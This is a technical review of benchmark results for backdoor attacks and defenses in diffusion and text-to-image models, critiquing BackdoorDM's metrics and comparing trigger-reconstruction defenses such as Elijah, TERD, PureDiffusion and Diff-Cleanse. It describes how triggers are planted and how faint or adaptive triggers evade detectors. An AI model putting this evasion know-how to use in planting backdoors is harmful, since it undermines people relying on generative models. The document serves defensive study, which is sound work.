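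The first three items overlap, so some mistakes lower the score more than others. A picture of three brown dogs on a beach fails only "three black dogs" and scores 75%, the same as a picture of three black dogs in a garden. A picture of three black cats on a beach fails all three dog questions and scores 25%, so drawing the wrong animal loses three times as many points as drawing the wrong setting.

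For backdoors that replace an object, the PSR leaves out that object and its description, so a high PSR mostly means that the picture kept the requested surroundings. If the backdoor turns dogs into cats, only "beach" remains from the example prompt. Three black cats on a beach and one gray cat on a beach both get a PSR of 100%, although only the first picture keeps the number and color the user asked for.

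For object replacement, PSR and ACC cannot be subtracted from each other, because PSR skips the questions about the main object, which may be harder to satisfy. EvilEdit's PSR on Stable Diffusion 1.5 is higher than its ACC (85.25% versus 83.01%), but this doesn't mean that the trigger improved the pictures.

For ASR, GPT-4o answers one question, such as "Does this image contain any cat?", so a dog left in the picture does not count against the attack. GPT-4o's instructions also include the trigger and the target, which might make it more likely to report the target. The instructions cover patches, replaced objects and styles, but not added objects, the only other type of target that needs a judge.

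Lin and colleagues also calculate ASR and ACC with an image classifier called ViT. They first collect all the labels that fit an object, so that any breed of cat counts as a cat.

In AlphaNeural's copy of the results, every ASR measured with GPT-4o is a multiple of 0.1%, as expected if each figure came from 1,000 pictures. With that many pictures, chance alone moves an ASR near 60% by about three percentage points in either direction. The large differences between attacks are therefore real for the triggers tested, but a gap of one or two points could easily be due to chance. For MSE, FID and LPIPS, Lin and colleagues generate 10,000 pictures per model.

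### What the four defenses achieved

Elijah and TERD try to reconstruct a trigger hidden in the noise. T2IShield uses cross-attention maps to look for triggered prompts, then locates the trigger and edits the model to neutralize it. Textual perturbation makes small changes to every prompt to try to break the trigger. Because Elijah and TERD work on noise and the other two work on prompts, no defense is tested against all nine attacks.

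The appendix of the BackdoorDM paper contains these results:

| Defense | Attack | Result |
|---|---|---|
| TERD | Three noise-space attacks | Correct on 100% of triggered noise and 100% of clean noise |
| Elijah | BadDiffusion | MSE rises by 0.34 |
| Elijah | VillanDiffusion | MSE rises by 0.13 |
| Elijah | TrojDiff | MSE rises by 0.04 |
| Elijah | InviBackdoor | MSE rises by 0.00 |
| T2IShield | Object replacement | ASR, PSR and ACC all fall to 0 |
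| Textual perturbation | BadT2I | ASR rises by 43 points |

The paper also tests T2IShield and textual perturbation on a text-to-image model whose backdoor target is a fixed image. Lin and colleagues consider those results limited too.

#### TERD

TERD's result amounts to a true positive rate of 100% and a false positive rate of 0%. No detector can do better, but the task is easy for a defender who has recovered the trigger. For example, a trigger that covers a patch of 14 by 14 pixels and adds 0.5 to each pixel's three color values changes 14 × 14 × 3 = 588 numbers. The defender can add up those numbers in a noise sample and divide by √588, about 24.2. For clean noise, whose entries have a standard deviation of 1, the result is centered on 0 with a standard deviation of 1. For triggered noise, it is centered on 0.5 × 24.2, or about 12.1.

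A threshold halfway between the two would misclassify fewer than one sample in a billion. A defender with only a rough copy of the trigger could do nearly as well, so TERD's perfect score mostly shows that its reconstructions were good enough for the triggers in this test. The test also used BadDiffusion, TrojDiff and VillanDiffusion, the attacks that TERD was mainly designed to detect.

#### Elijah

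A successful backdoor produces pictures close to the target, so a defense that removes it should raise the MSE. Elijah raised the MSE for BadDiffusion, to 0.36 if the undefended model started at the 0.02 that Lin and colleagues report for BadDiffusion elsewhere. Pictures with an MSE of 0.36 are far from the target.

The rises for the other attacks are harder to interpret because very different outcomes can produce the same average. If the repair made some triggered pictures fail completely, adding 0.34 to the MSE of each, and left the rest unchanged, TrojDiff's rise of 0.04 would mean that about 12% of the pictures failed, and VillanDiffusion's 0.13 would mean about 38%. Alternatively, every picture might still show the target but with slightly wrong colors, in which case the repair would have stopped none of the attacks. For example, on a scale from 0 to 1, making a perfect copy of the target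 too bright by 0.2 at every pixel also raises its MSE by 0.04.

An ASR with a fixed distance threshold would separate these cases. The InviBackdoor result is clear without one, because the triggered images' average distance from the target was the same to two decimals before and after the repair. A user would also need the repaired model's FID before calling the repair a success.

### Why T2IShield's zeros are suspicious

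For backdoors that replace an object, T2IShield's row at first looks like a complete victory. The target never appears. But the table reports changes from the undefended model, and the drops in PSR and ACC are exactly as large as the original scores. The object version of BadT2I on Stable Diffusion 1.5 shows what this means:

| Score | Undefended | Change with T2IShield | Defended |
|---|---|---|---|
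| ASR | 40.30 | −40.30 | 0 |
| PSR | 82.19 | −82.19 | 0 |
| ACC | 83.94 | −83.94 | 0 |

An ACC of zero means that the judge found nothing the user had asked for in any picture from a clean prompt. For example, the prompt "three black dogs on a beach" would produce a picture with no dogs and no beach. A generator that returned random photographs would score higher, since some of them would match part of the prompt by chance. Yet ranking defenses by ASR alone would put T2IShield first.

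There are at least three possible explanations:

1. T2IShield refused every prompt, clean ones included, and the evaluation counted each missing picture as a zero.
2. The editing step damaged the model so badly that it produced only blank or meaningless pictures.
3. Something went wrong in the evaluation. For example, a program may have failed to find the pictures, recorded zeros and subtracted the original scores.

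A separate test of T2IShield provides some evidence about the first explanation. Zhai (2025) compared T2IShield's two detectors with a new one on Stable Diffusion 1.5, using captions from a Flickr photo collection. The results are reported as AUROC, the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen triggered prompt as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one. An AUROC of 50% is no better than chance, and 100% is perfect.

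The two detectors reached AUROCs of 98.8% and 96.8% against the object version of Rickrolling, but only 54.6% and 57.3% against EvilEdit and between 50.9% and 62.8% against two versions of BadT2I. A detector with an AUROC near 50% can block nearly all triggered prompts only by blocking nearly all clean ones too. Zeros everywhere for BadT2I and EvilEdit could therefore come from a detector with a very strict threshold.

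That explanation fits Rickrolling less well. With an AUROC of 98.8%, a sensible threshold would have let most clean prompts through, and ACC would have stayed well above zero. The threshold could still have been wrong, because AUROC measures how well a detector ranks prompts and doesn't depend on the threshold chosen. Zhai's figures therefore make the first explanation possible for some attacks but don't rule out the other two.

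Another clue is that the ASRs are exactly zero. If the defended model still produced recognizable pictures, and GPT-4o wrongly reported a cat in 1% of them, a test with 1,000 pictures would give about ten false successes and an ASR of 1%. The chance of getting none would be about one in 23,000. The zeros therefore rule out a slightly damaged model, but not a ruined one, because GPT-4o might never report a cat in pictures of pure noise.

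Other researchers can check this using existing backdoored models. AlphaNeural's page for these models says that the benchmark's defense and evaluation programs can use the files directly. Researchers could run T2IShield on one of the models and count how many prompts it refuses. If T2IShield refuses none, they could look at the pictures to see whether the model still works. This takes a moderate amount of computing, as Lin and colleagues could run each of their experiments on one graphics card with less than 49 GB of memory.

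Until someone does so, the zeros should not count as evidence that T2IShield removes these backdoors. They are also weak evidence that T2IShield ruins models, because the evaluation may be faulty.

### When a defense strengthens the attack

Textual perturbation, though meant as a defense, raised BadT2I's ASR by 43 percentage points. This must refer to the object version if the test used Stable Diffusion 1.5, because the other two versions already had ASRs of 99.6% and 91.3% on that model and could not rise that far. The object version's ASR would have risen from 40.3% to about 83%.

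Chance cannot explain such a rise across 1,000 pictures. One possible cause is that the perturbation misspells "dog" and leaves the trigger intact. The trigger pushes the picture toward a cat and the word "dog" pushes it toward a dog, so misspelling "dog" makes a cat more likely.

The altered wording might also explain the 43 points, regardless of the backdoor. If the perturbation replaced "dog" with a vaguer word such as "pet", even a clean model would draw cats more often, and GPT-4o would count each cat as a successful attack. Running the same altered prompts through a clean model would test this. If its pictures also contained many cats, the wording would account for most of the 43 points, but if they contained none, the perturbation would be helping the backdoor.

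Either way, the result suggests that random changes to a prompt can do harm. A defender who can't recognize the trigger also can't make sure that the changes alter it.

### Samplers, data and model versions

A backdoor's strength depends heavily on the set-up, which affects how one should judge the defenses. When Lin and colleagues changed the sampler, BadDiffusion's MSE rose from 0.02 to 0.36. This agrees with Chou and colleagues' earlier finding that BadDiffusion fails with deterministic samplers.

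The new value equals the one BadDiffusion would have after Elijah's repair if the repair also started from 0.02. In that case, switching samplers would protect a user from this attack as much as running a trigger search and retraining the model. VillanDiffusion adapts to different samplers, so switching should not work against it. Elijah's smaller effect on VillanDiffusion is therefore more informative than its large effect on BadDiffusion.

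The attacks also did poorly on larger images. On CelebA-HQ, with half the training data poisoned and 50 passes through the data, BadDiffusion had an MSE of 0.26 and VillanDiffusion had 0.35. Their FIDs were 57.43 and 40.55, which Lin and colleagues consider high. The trigger was a pair of eyeglasses and the target was a cat, the same combination Chou and colleagues had used successfully against a face generator in 2022. Lin and colleagues suspect that the models needed more training. A defense tested on these models would have had little to remove, and an evaluator who didn't know this might have thought the defense had stopped the attack.

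In the CIFAR-10 tests, the effect of the poison rate depended on the attack. As it rose, BadDiffusion and VillanDiffusion produced images closer to the target but worse ordinary images, while TrojDiff's results hardly changed. Lin and colleagues suggest this is probably because TrojDiff adds poisoned examples to the original data, while the other two alter existing examples. A high poison rate therefore reduces the number of clean training images under BadDiffusion but not under TrojDiff, so the same 10% poison rate can describe rather different training sets.

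Among the text-trigger attacks, the change from Stable Diffusion 1.5 to 2.0 made a large difference. These are the changes in percentage points, calculated from the scores on AlphaNeural's page:

| Attack | ASR | PSR | ACC |
|---|---|---|---|
| DreamBooth | −46.9 | +3.7 | +0.4 |
| BadT2I, object version | −32.0 | +9.8 | +1.5 |
| BadT2I, patch version | −31.9 | −22.6 | +6.3 |
| Textual Inversion | −21.0 | +36.8 | +1.5 |
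| Rickrolling, object version | −13.1 | +3.0 | +1.8 |
| EvilEdit | −8.5 | −8.7 | −6.4 |
| BadT2I, style version | −1.5 | +0.6 | +3.3 |
| Rickrolling, style version | −0.8 | −3.0 | +0.8 |

All eight attacks have a lower ASR on Stable Diffusion 2.0 than on version 1.5. The drop for the two style attacks is small enough that it could be chance, while DreamBooth almost stopped working. Version 2.0 has a different text encoder, which may make some backdoors harder to plant. The attacks' settings may also have suited version 1.5, for which several of their inventors chose them, and retuning them might recover much of the loss. The table does not show whether version 2.0 is more resistant or the attacks were less well tuned for it.

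Some of the numbers for version 2.0 are doubtful. Textual Inversion and the patch version of BadT2I have identical scores, which also appear in the BackdoorDM paper, so they are not a copying error on AlphaNeural. These two attacks also have by far the largest changes in PSR, one down and one up, while no other attack's PSR changed by more than ten points. At least one of the two rows is probably wrong, but it is unclear from the scores which.

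EvilEdit's PSR and ACC on version 2.0 are both 76.60%. This may be a coincidence, since only one number repeats, but EvilEdit is also the only attack whose ACC fell, so the ACC could be an accidental copy of the PSR. The main finding is the same without the two doubtful rows and EvilEdit's ACC, because the other six attacks still have a lower ASR on version 2.0.

Evaluations of defenses should report the ASR both with and without the defense. A defense that cut DreamBooth's ASR to zero would lower it by 51.3 percentage points on version 1.5 but by only 4.4 points on version 2.0, and some of those 4.4 points may be judging errors.

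### What the benchmark does not test

BackdoorDM tests published attacks, none of which adapts to the defenses. An attacker who knew about TERD could try to weaken the trigger until triggered noise looked like clean noise. In the earlier example, the trigger shifted 588 numbers by 0.5, and a simple sum separated the two kinds of noise by 12.1 standard deviations. If the attacker reduced the shift to 0.05, the separation would shrink to 1.2 standard deviations, and even a defender who knew the exact trigger would misclassify about 27% of the samples. Weakening the trigger would also make the attack harder, because the model itself has to recognize the trigger. TERD's score of 100% doesn't show whether it would detect a trigger that was weakened this way but still worked.

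BackdoorDM also tested each attack with too few triggers to support a general conclusion. In the tests of poison rates, the trigger was a gray box for BadDiffusion and VillanDiffusion and a picture of Hello Kitty for TrojDiff, all with a cat as the target. If a defense does worse against TrojDiff, the cause could be TrojDiff's training method or its trigger, which covers the whole image. Researchers could separate the two by testing every attack with the same set of triggers, including small, large, faint and irregular ones. Repeating each combination would also show how much the results vary between training runs.

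The benchmark has no results for false alarms on clean models. TERD's perfect score on clean noise covers only harmless inputs to a backdoored model. Elijah and TERD both include a procedure for judging whether a model is backdoored, but a trigger search always returns some pattern, even when there is no trigger. The procedure has to reject that pattern as meaningless. Measuring how often it fails to do so requires running it on many clean models, preferably ones with different training data and random starting weights.

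Finally, the models are old. Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 2.0 both came out in 2022, and the noise-space tests rely mostly on generators of 32-by-32-pixel images. Stable Diffusion 3, released in 2024, replaced the earlier denoising network with a transformer that processes text and image together. It has no separate cross-attention layers like those that T2IShield examines and EvilEdit alters, so both methods would need changes before they could be tested on it.

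## How do defenses reconstruct a trigger hidden in the noise?

A backdoored model starts from noise that contains the trigger and ends with a clean copy of the attacker's target image, so the trigger must fade over the denoising steps. In BadDiffusion and VillanDiffusion, the network's output on triggered noise includes a share of the trigger, which the sampler then subtracts. Even without knowing the target, a defender can search for a pattern that has this effect, where adding it to the noise makes a share of it appear in the network's output.

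Four defenses from 2023 and 2024 search for the trigger: Elijah, TERD, PureDiffusion and Diff-Cleanse. All four did very well in their creators' tests, but other researchers who re-ran Elijah and TERD often got much worse results.

### An example with one number

Suppose that a picture consists of a single number. Ordinary starting noise ε is then a random number, usually between −2 and 2, and the trigger adds 8 to it. (Real triggers make smaller changes to hundreds of numbers.)

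Let α_t be the factor by which ᾱ_t shrinks at step t, so that α_T is 0.98 in a standard DDPM. BadDiffusion's equations require the first denoising step to remove a share 1 − √0.98 of the trigger, about 1%, which is 0.08 for a trigger of 8. The sampler multiplies the network's output by about 0.02 before subtracting it, so the output must contain about 4, or half the trigger, in addition to the noise. If the noise ε is 0.3, the network should return 4.3 when it receives 8.3 with the trigger, and 0.3 when it receives 0.3 without it.

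A defender who doesn't know the trigger can add a candidate τ to many random draws of ε and average the network's outputs. The random parts cancel out, and the average should equal half of τ if the candidate is right:

| Candidate τ | Average output | Half of τ | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | about 2 | 1 | about 1 |
| 7 | 3 | 3.5 | 0.5 |
| 8 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| 9 | 5 | 4.5 | 0.5 |

The network treats inputs near 2 as ordinary noise and returns them almost unchanged, but it treats inputs near 7, 8 or 9 as triggered and subtracts 4 from them. The gap disappears both at the true trigger and at 0, where there is no trigger. A search therefore needs a good starting point or some other way to avoid ending up at 0.

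### Elijah: one denoising step

An, Chou and colleagues (2023), in *Elijah*, presented the first method for both detecting and removing backdoors in diffusion models. The team included the three inventors of BadDiffusion and VillanDiffusion. Elijah does the same calculation as in the example, but for every pixel at once. It looks for the pattern τ that minimizes

L(τ) = ‖E_ε[ε_θ(ε + τ, T)] − λτ‖

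where E_ε is the average over random draws of noise and λ is 0.5. The search starts with random values between 0 and 1 and improves them by gradient descent. It only uses step T, so it never has to generate a picture.

An and colleagues chose 0.5 because it gave the best detection results when they tried values from 0 to 1 on some of their models. The example shows why this value suits BadDiffusion, but it does not suit TrojDiff, which removes the trigger through its special sampling procedure. According to the equations in *TERD*, a TrojDiff network only has to predict the noise, so the right value would be 0.

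Because the search returns a pattern even for a clean model, Elijah generates 16 pictures from noise with the pattern added and calculates two scores. The uniformity score is the average distance between pairs of pictures, which is low if they all show the same target. The total variation measures how much neighboring pixels differ. It tends to be high for clean models, because an unfamiliar pattern in the noise makes them produce poor, noisy pictures.

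A defender can use these scores in two ways to decide whether a model is backdoored. One is to train a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees, on clean models and on models backdoored with a different attack. The other requires only clean models, and the defender sets a threshold that 5% of them fall below and flags any model that scores lower.

An and colleagues tested Elijah on 151 clean models and 296 models backdoored with BadDiffusion, TrojDiff or VillanDiffusion. The random forest classified about 98% of models correctly for TrojDiff and 100% for the other two attacks. With the thresholds, Elijah detected 92% to 100% of the backdoored models, depending on the attack and the score. It also detected every backdoor in separate tests with white-square triggers from 3 by 3 to 9 by 9 pixels and with poison rates from 5% to 90%.

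There is less evidence on false alarms. The researchers used 80% of the clean models for training, which left about 30 for testing. A detector that raises no false alarms on 30 clean models could still have a false positive rate of almost 10%.

Elijah removes a backdoor by retraining the model with two loss terms. The first trains it to respond to triggered noise as a frozen copy responds to ordinary noise, and the second keeps its response to ordinary noise the same. Together they disabled the attacker's trigger within 20 updates, but a new search found another pattern that still produced the target. An and colleagues therefore added normal training on clean pictures, which the backdoored model can generate itself. The ASR then fell by 96% for score-based models and by 100% for the others, while FID rose by an average of 3%.

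### TERD: comparing two noise samples

TERD avoids having to guess how much of the trigger the network's output contains. It adds the same candidate trigger to two noise samples, ε₁ and ε₂, and compares the network's errors:

L(τ) = ‖[ε_θ(x_t(ε₁, τ), t) − ε₁] − [ε_θ(x_t(ε₂, τ), t) − ε₂]‖ − w‖τ‖

At the true trigger, both errors contain the same share of the trigger, so they cancel regardless of its size. In the one-number example, noise samples of 0.3 and −0.5 give inputs of 8.3 and 7.5 and outputs of 4.3 and 3.5, so both errors are 4. For a TrojDiff model, both errors would be 0, and the loss would work equally well. The last term, with a small weight w, rewards larger patterns, which keeps the search from collapsing to zero.

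A wrong candidate can also make the errors match. In the example, a candidate of 7 gives an error of 3 for both samples. The loss therefore rules out many patterns but does not always identify the exact trigger.

The noisy input x_t also depends on the target, which the defender doesn't know. *TERD* deals with this in two stages:

1. Estimate the trigger. The search uses only the noisiest 1% of steps, where the target has almost vanished, and puts a random image in its place.
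2. Refine the estimate. The program uses the estimated trigger to generate a picture in ten steps and treats that picture as the target. It can then also use the least noisy steps, where the target is most visible.

TERD's second stage brings the reconstructed trigger only somewhat closer to the true one, but it greatly improves the detector's ability to recognize clean models. The average distance to the true trigger was 21.9 with the first stage alone and 18.3 with both. For scale, a CIFAR-10-sized pattern of random numbers between 0 and 1 is about 32 away from a pattern of all zeros. The trained detector correctly passed only a third of the clean models with the first stage alone, compared with all of them when TERD used both stages.

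#### Testing inputs and models

TERD checks a noise sample by comparing how probable it is under two normal distributions. The first describes ordinary noise, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The second has the recovered trigger τ as its mean and TrojDiff's blending factor γ as its standard deviation. TERD blocks the sample if it is more probable under the second distribution.

For BadDiffusion and VillanDiffusion, γ is 1, but for TrojDiff, TERD has to search for γ along with the trigger. *Noise in Diffusion Models Is a Learnable Input* (2026) describes the attacker's trade-off between a larger γ, which makes triggered noise harder to distinguish from ordinary noise, and a smaller one, which can leave traces of the trigger in the finished picture.

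To judge a model, TERD measures how far apart the two curves are at each pixel value i, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

d_i = ½(γ² + τ_i² − 1) − ln γ

This is zero when the curves are the same, and it equals τ_i²/2 when γ is 1. TERD then takes the mean and variance of d_i over the whole image. On a clean model, the search should return a pattern close to zero, so both should be small.

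The mean and variance of d_i are useful for detecting different triggers. Suppose a trigger adds 0.5 to every value in a 14-by-14 patch of a 32-by-32 picture. Then d_i is 0.125 inside the patch and 0 elsewhere, which gives a mean of 0.024 and a variance of 0.0024. If the trigger adds 0.5 everywhere, the mean rises to 0.125 but the variance is zero. TrojDiff with γ = 0.6 across the whole picture would have a mean of at least 0.19, even if the trigger were too faint to see, because the reduced noise strength alone raises d_i.

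A defender with only clean models flags any model whose mean or variance is more than three standard deviations above the clean average. If the defender also has some backdoored models, they can train a small neural network on the mean and variance.

The main test in *TERD* used 100 clean and 120 backdoored models, and 50,000 noise samples for the input test. The attacks were BadDiffusion, TrojDiff and VillanDiffusion, each in six settings on CIFAR-10. TERD had a true positive rate (TPR) and a true negative rate (the share of clean cases it passed) of 100% in every setting. The result was the same on two collections of celebrity faces, with triggers from 4 by 4 to 14 by 14 pixels, and with poison rates from 2% to 20%. Reconstructing a trigger took between 11 and 25 minutes, less than 1% of the model's training time.

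With no false alarms among 100 clean models, the true false positive rate (FPR) could still be as high as 3%. That would be a serious problem for someone scanning thousands of mostly clean models.

### PureDiffusion: many denoising steps

A pattern can pass Elijah's test at step T by accident and then fail to produce the target over the remaining steps. Truong and Le (2024), in *PureDiffusion*, therefore require the pattern to behave like a trigger over several steps. Their search minimizes

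L(τ) = E‖ε_θ(x_t, t) − λ_t τ‖²

for randomly chosen steps t. To get x_t, the program starts with noise plus τ and actually runs the model down to step t. The calculation from the one-number example gives the share λ_t for BadDiffusion at any step:

λ_t = (1 − √α_t)√(1 − ᾱ_t)/(1 − α_t)

Truong and Le criticize Elijah for setting λ_t to 0.5 without justification, but their own formula gives 0.5025 at step T for the noise schedule in their experiments. This value hardly changes over the next 50 steps, the only ones that either version of PureDiffusion uses. The more accurate λ_t therefore can't explain much of PureDiffusion's advantage on BadDiffusion. The advantage more likely comes from running the model for several steps and rejecting patterns that stop working along the way.

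The formula for λ_t doesn't depend on the trigger or target, but it differs between attacks, and a defender doesn't know which attack to expect. PureDiffusion can instead plant a second backdoor with a known trigger in a copy of the suspect model and measure λ_t there. The defender must still choose an attack for the second backdoor, and the measured values might not fit if the original attacker used a different trigger schedule.

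In the 2024 version, Truong and Le tested ten combinations of trigger and target on BadDiffusion models. Their recovered triggers produced the target at least as often as Elijah's in all ten. When the trigger was a large stop sign and the target was a hat, the success rate was 69% for PureDiffusion's trigger, 0% for Elijah's and 75% for the attacker's own. All the success rates are multiples of 6.25%, which suggests each comes from only 16 pictures.

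The extended version, *A Dual-Purpose Framework for Backdoor Defense and Backdoor Amplification in Diffusion Models*, adds a second search that compares two noise samples, much as TERD does. The first search is better at finding a pattern that activates the backdoor, and the second brings the pattern closer to the attacker's. In one comparison, the first search alone found a pattern with an ASR of 93% and a distance of 29.8 from the true trigger. The second alone found one with an ASR of 73% and a distance of 19.3. Using both searches gave an ASR of 93% and a distance of 18.3.

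PureDiffusion then flags a model if it fails either of two tests. A model fails the first if pictures generated without the recovered trigger differ from one another at least five times as much as pictures generated with it. The second is a KL test like TERD's.

The extended paper tested all three defenses on 100 clean and 200 backdoored models. Its "default" triggers came from the original attack papers, while the "difficult" ones included warning signs and a larger stop sign. Each cell shows the TPR, followed by the FPR:

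| Attack and triggers | Elijah | TERD | PureDiffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadDiffusion, default | 89% / 53% | 96% / 0% | 100% / 0% |
| BadDiffusion, difficult | 25% / 50% | 12% / 0% | 93% / 0% |
| TrojDiff, default | 43% / 13% | 93% / 0% | 100% / 0% |
| TrojDiff, difficult | 16% / 17% | 65% / 0% | 98% / 0% |
| VillanDiffusion, default | 12% / 40% | 89% / 4% | 100% / 0% |
| VillanDiffusion, difficult | 8% / 32% | 6% / 14% | 76% / 4% |

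TERD's near-perfect results on the default triggers mostly match those from its original test, but it missed most of the BadDiffusion and VillanDiffusion models with the difficult triggers. Truong and Le chose these difficult triggers to challenge existing defenses, so the table shows that TERD can fail but not how often it would fail on a typical trigger.

The target also affects how hard a trigger is to recover. On DDPM models with one of the warning signs as the trigger, TERD's recovered pattern had an ASR of 97% for a cat target but 0% for a hat target. Ranking triggers by difficulty without varying the target would therefore be misleading.

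Results for the same combination can also change between experiments, so a single run of a trigger search is weak evidence. With this warning sign and the hat, Elijah's recovered trigger had an ASR of 19% in the 2024 paper and 78% in the extended one.

### Diff-Cleanse: searching for repetitive pictures

Diff-Cleanse compares finished pictures rather than the network's individual outputs. A backdoored model keeps producing the same picture when given its trigger, so Diff-Cleanse searches for a pattern that makes the pictures as similar as possible. It uses CLIP to turn each picture into a vector and tries to increase the average cosine similarity between the vectors.

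Clean models also have patterns that make their pictures alike, but those pictures are usually plain colors or noise. *Diff-Cleanse* excludes these patterns by penalizing pictures with very low or very high entropy, a measure of how varied their pixel values are. Without this penalty, detection accuracy fell from 97–100% to 51–75%.

The defense flags a model if at least half the pictures are near-copies of one another, so it needs no other models to train a detector or set a threshold. The main test covered 177 clean and 196 backdoored models. Accuracy was 97% for VillanDiffusion models that were trained on CIFAR-10 and used deterministic samplers. It was 100% for every other group, including TrojDiff models whose target was a class of pictures, such as horses. When the target was a class, the recovered triggers produced the right class 71% to 73% of the time, compared with a success rate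 of at least 83% for fixed images.

*Diff-Cleanse* also shows that a defense can detect a backdoor without recovering a working trigger. On VillanDiffusion models trained on celebrity faces and using deterministic samplers, Elijah classified every model correctly, but its recovered triggers never produced the target, so a defender would have had no picture of the target to confirm the warning.

#### Removing the backdoor by pruning

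Once it has a trigger, Diff-Cleanse removes the channels that the backdoor depends on. A channel is a part of the network that computes one set of features. To score a channel's importance, Diff-Cleanse multiplies each of its weights by the slope of the training loss with respect to that weight, then adds up the sizes of the products. The size of each product approximates how much the loss would change if that weight were zero. Diff-Cleanse scores the channels once on clean inputs and once on triggered inputs, then deletes those that matter much more for the triggered inputs.

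The program deleted 1% to 2% of the channels, then fine-tuned the model on pictures the model had generated, with the unpruned model as a reference. ASR fell by 78 to 100 percentage points, and FID rose by about 3 to 4. A general pruning method, which deletes the channels that contribute least to ordinary pictures, had to remove 5% to 13% of them to get the same drop in ASR, and it damaged image quality more.

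The pruning worked even when the recovered trigger rarely produced the target. A rough copy of the trigger may activate many of the same channels, so removing a backdoor may require less precision than reproducing the target.

### How the results for Elijah changed

Elijah is the oldest of the four defenses, and all three later ones were compared with it. The table shows the share of models Elijah classified correctly in each test. The figures for the TERD paper are calculated from the paper's separate rates for 100 clean and 120 backdoored models.

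| Test | BadDiffusion | TrojDiff | VillanDiffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| An and colleagues | 100% | 98% | 100% |
| *TERD* | 74% | 55% | 35% |
| *Diff-Cleanse* | 100% | 100% | 50% to 100% |
| *A Dual-Purpose Framework for Backdoor Defense and Backdoor Amplification in Diffusion Models*, default triggers | 75% | 58% | 28% |

In the TERD test, Elijah reached 55% accuracy on TrojDiff by labeling every model backdoored. On VillanDiffusion, its accuracy was as low as 28%. Uninformative features should give accuracy near the level of guessing, so this result suggests that Elijah's features did differ between clean and backdoored models, but that the detector had learned the wrong threshold from other models.

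All three re-runs come from people who were proposing a competing defense and had little reason to tune Elijah carefully, while An and colleagues had reason to tune it well. BackdoorDM, which did not propose a new defense, also found that Elijah's repairs had little effect on some attacks. Elijah's original accuracy of nearly 100% is therefore best read as the accuracy it can reach when its detector has been trained on similar models.

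*TEMPO-Diffusion* (2026) re-ran Elijah on newer backdoored models and found that λ = 1 generally gave clearer triggers than λ = 0.5. BackdoorDM independently confirmed TERD's perfect input detection on standard triggers, while the high detection rates for PureDiffusion and Diff-Cleanse come from their creators' own tests.

### What the searches assume

All four defenses assume that the attacker adds the same pattern to every noise sample. If the pattern changed from one sample to the next, the defenses would have no single τ to find. The searches also return only one pattern at a time. This may be enough to flag a model with several triggers, but removing the backdoor for one trigger could leave the others in place.

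The other assumptions affect only some parts of each defense:

| Assumption | What depends on it |
|---|---|
| The network's output contains a known share of the trigger | Elijah's search and PureDiffusion's first search |
| Triggered pictures look alike | Elijah's uniformity score, PureDiffusion's picture test, Diff-Cleanse's search and detection |
| The target looks like an ordinary picture | Elijah's total variation score, Diff-Cleanse's entropy penalty |
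| The trigger differs clearly from ordinary noise | TERD's input and model tests, PureDiffusion's KL test |

Truong and Le tested two of these assumptions in the extended PureDiffusion paper. When they gave each backdoored model three targets, the picture test caught only 52% of the models, while the KL test caught 97%. When they kept the trigger weak enough to resemble ordinary noise, the picture test caught 97% and the KL test 24%. Together, the two tests caught at least 97% in either case. They did not report results for several targets combined with a weak trigger, which would challenge both tests.

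Most of the triggers in these experiments are recognizable patterns, such as boxes, signs and cartoon characters. *BadRSSD* (2026) presents an attack that TERD failed to stop, and attributes this failure to TERD's reliance on fixed, structured and localized triggers that show up in the pixels. "Localized" is too narrow, because TERD's own test included a Hello Kitty image blended into the entire noise sample. But the triggers on which TERD scored 100% were fixed, structured and visible in the pixels.

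The models also produced small images, most of them 32 by 32 pixels and the largest, of faces, 256 by 256. None was a general text-to-image model. Searching for a trigger in a larger model takes more memory and time, particularly for PureDiffusion, which has to trace the effect of each change to τ through as many as 50 passes of the network.

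## Which noise triggers escape reconstruction, and why?

A trigger search works best on a strong, fixed pattern in the noise, but attackers can use other triggers. In *DisDet*, Sui, Phan and colleagues (2024) built a test that needs little compute and caught the BadDiffusion and TrojDiff triggers every time. They then trained a trigger that passed the test 99.9% of the time. Later attack papers reported that defenses that try to reconstruct the trigger failed completely against their attacks. However, some of their numbers contradict each other, and a failed search doesn't prove that triggered noise looks the same as clean noise.

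### A trigger that passes a histogram test

The DisDet test examines one noise sample at a time. It sorts the sample's values (3,072 of them for a CIFAR-10 model) into 50 bins, calculates the share p_i in each bin, and compares these shares with the shares q_i for clean noise:

D = Σ p_i ln(p_i/q_i)

This is the KL divergence between the two histograms. Clean samples score slightly above zero by chance, so Sui and colleagues set the threshold at the clean average plus three standard deviations. On CIFAR-10 that is 0.031 + 3 × 0.012 = 0.067. Noise with TrojDiff's Hello Kitty trigger scored 0.183 on average, and noise with BadDiffusion's eyeglasses trigger scored 0.269. The test blocked all the triggered noise and let 99.8% of the clean samples through.

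*BadRSSD* repeated the test on a different kind of diffusion model and got weaker results. At a false positive rate (FPR) of 1%, the test caught 87% of BadDiffusion samples and 85% of TrojDiff samples. Clean noise scored at least 0.22, about seven times as high as in the original test, so the two set-ups are hard to compare.

Sui and colleagues adjusted a trigger to evade their own test, bringing its score well below the threshold, then trained a model to respond to it. On CIFAR-10, noise with this trigger scored 0.025, lower than the average for clean noise. The attack success rate (ASR) was 99.9% when the target was a single image and 80% to 82% when it was any picture of a horse.

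The trigger passes because a histogram ignores where each value is, so shuffling the values in a noise sample would not change the score. The attack multiplies the random noise by 0.6 before adding the trigger, which reduces the noise's variance to 0.36. For the mixture to have the usual variance of 1, the trigger has to supply the other 0.64. Its values must therefore look like random draws with a standard deviation of 0.8, although the attack reuses the same values every time.

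This also makes the trigger easy for a website to detect by comparing incoming noise samples with one another. Two samples that both contain the trigger would have a correlation of about 0.64, while the correlation between two clean samples is usually within 0.04 of zero.

The DisDet trigger violates the histogram test's assumption that a trigger changes the overall mix of values. Because the trigger is strong and always the same, it fits the obvious assumptions of trigger inversion. Sui and colleagues tested it only against their own detector, so it might not escape Elijah or TERD. TERD's input test compares values position by position, so preserving the overall mix would not evade it if inversion had recovered the trigger.

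### InviBackdoor: faint triggers and moving triggers

*Invisible Backdoor Attacks on Diffusion Models* (Li, Ma and Cheng, 2024) introduced the attack that BackdoorDM calls InviBackdoor. The attack alternates between two steps. The first adjusts the trigger so that the current model turns triggered noise into the target, while keeping every value of the trigger within a fixed limit. The second trains the model on clean and triggered examples.

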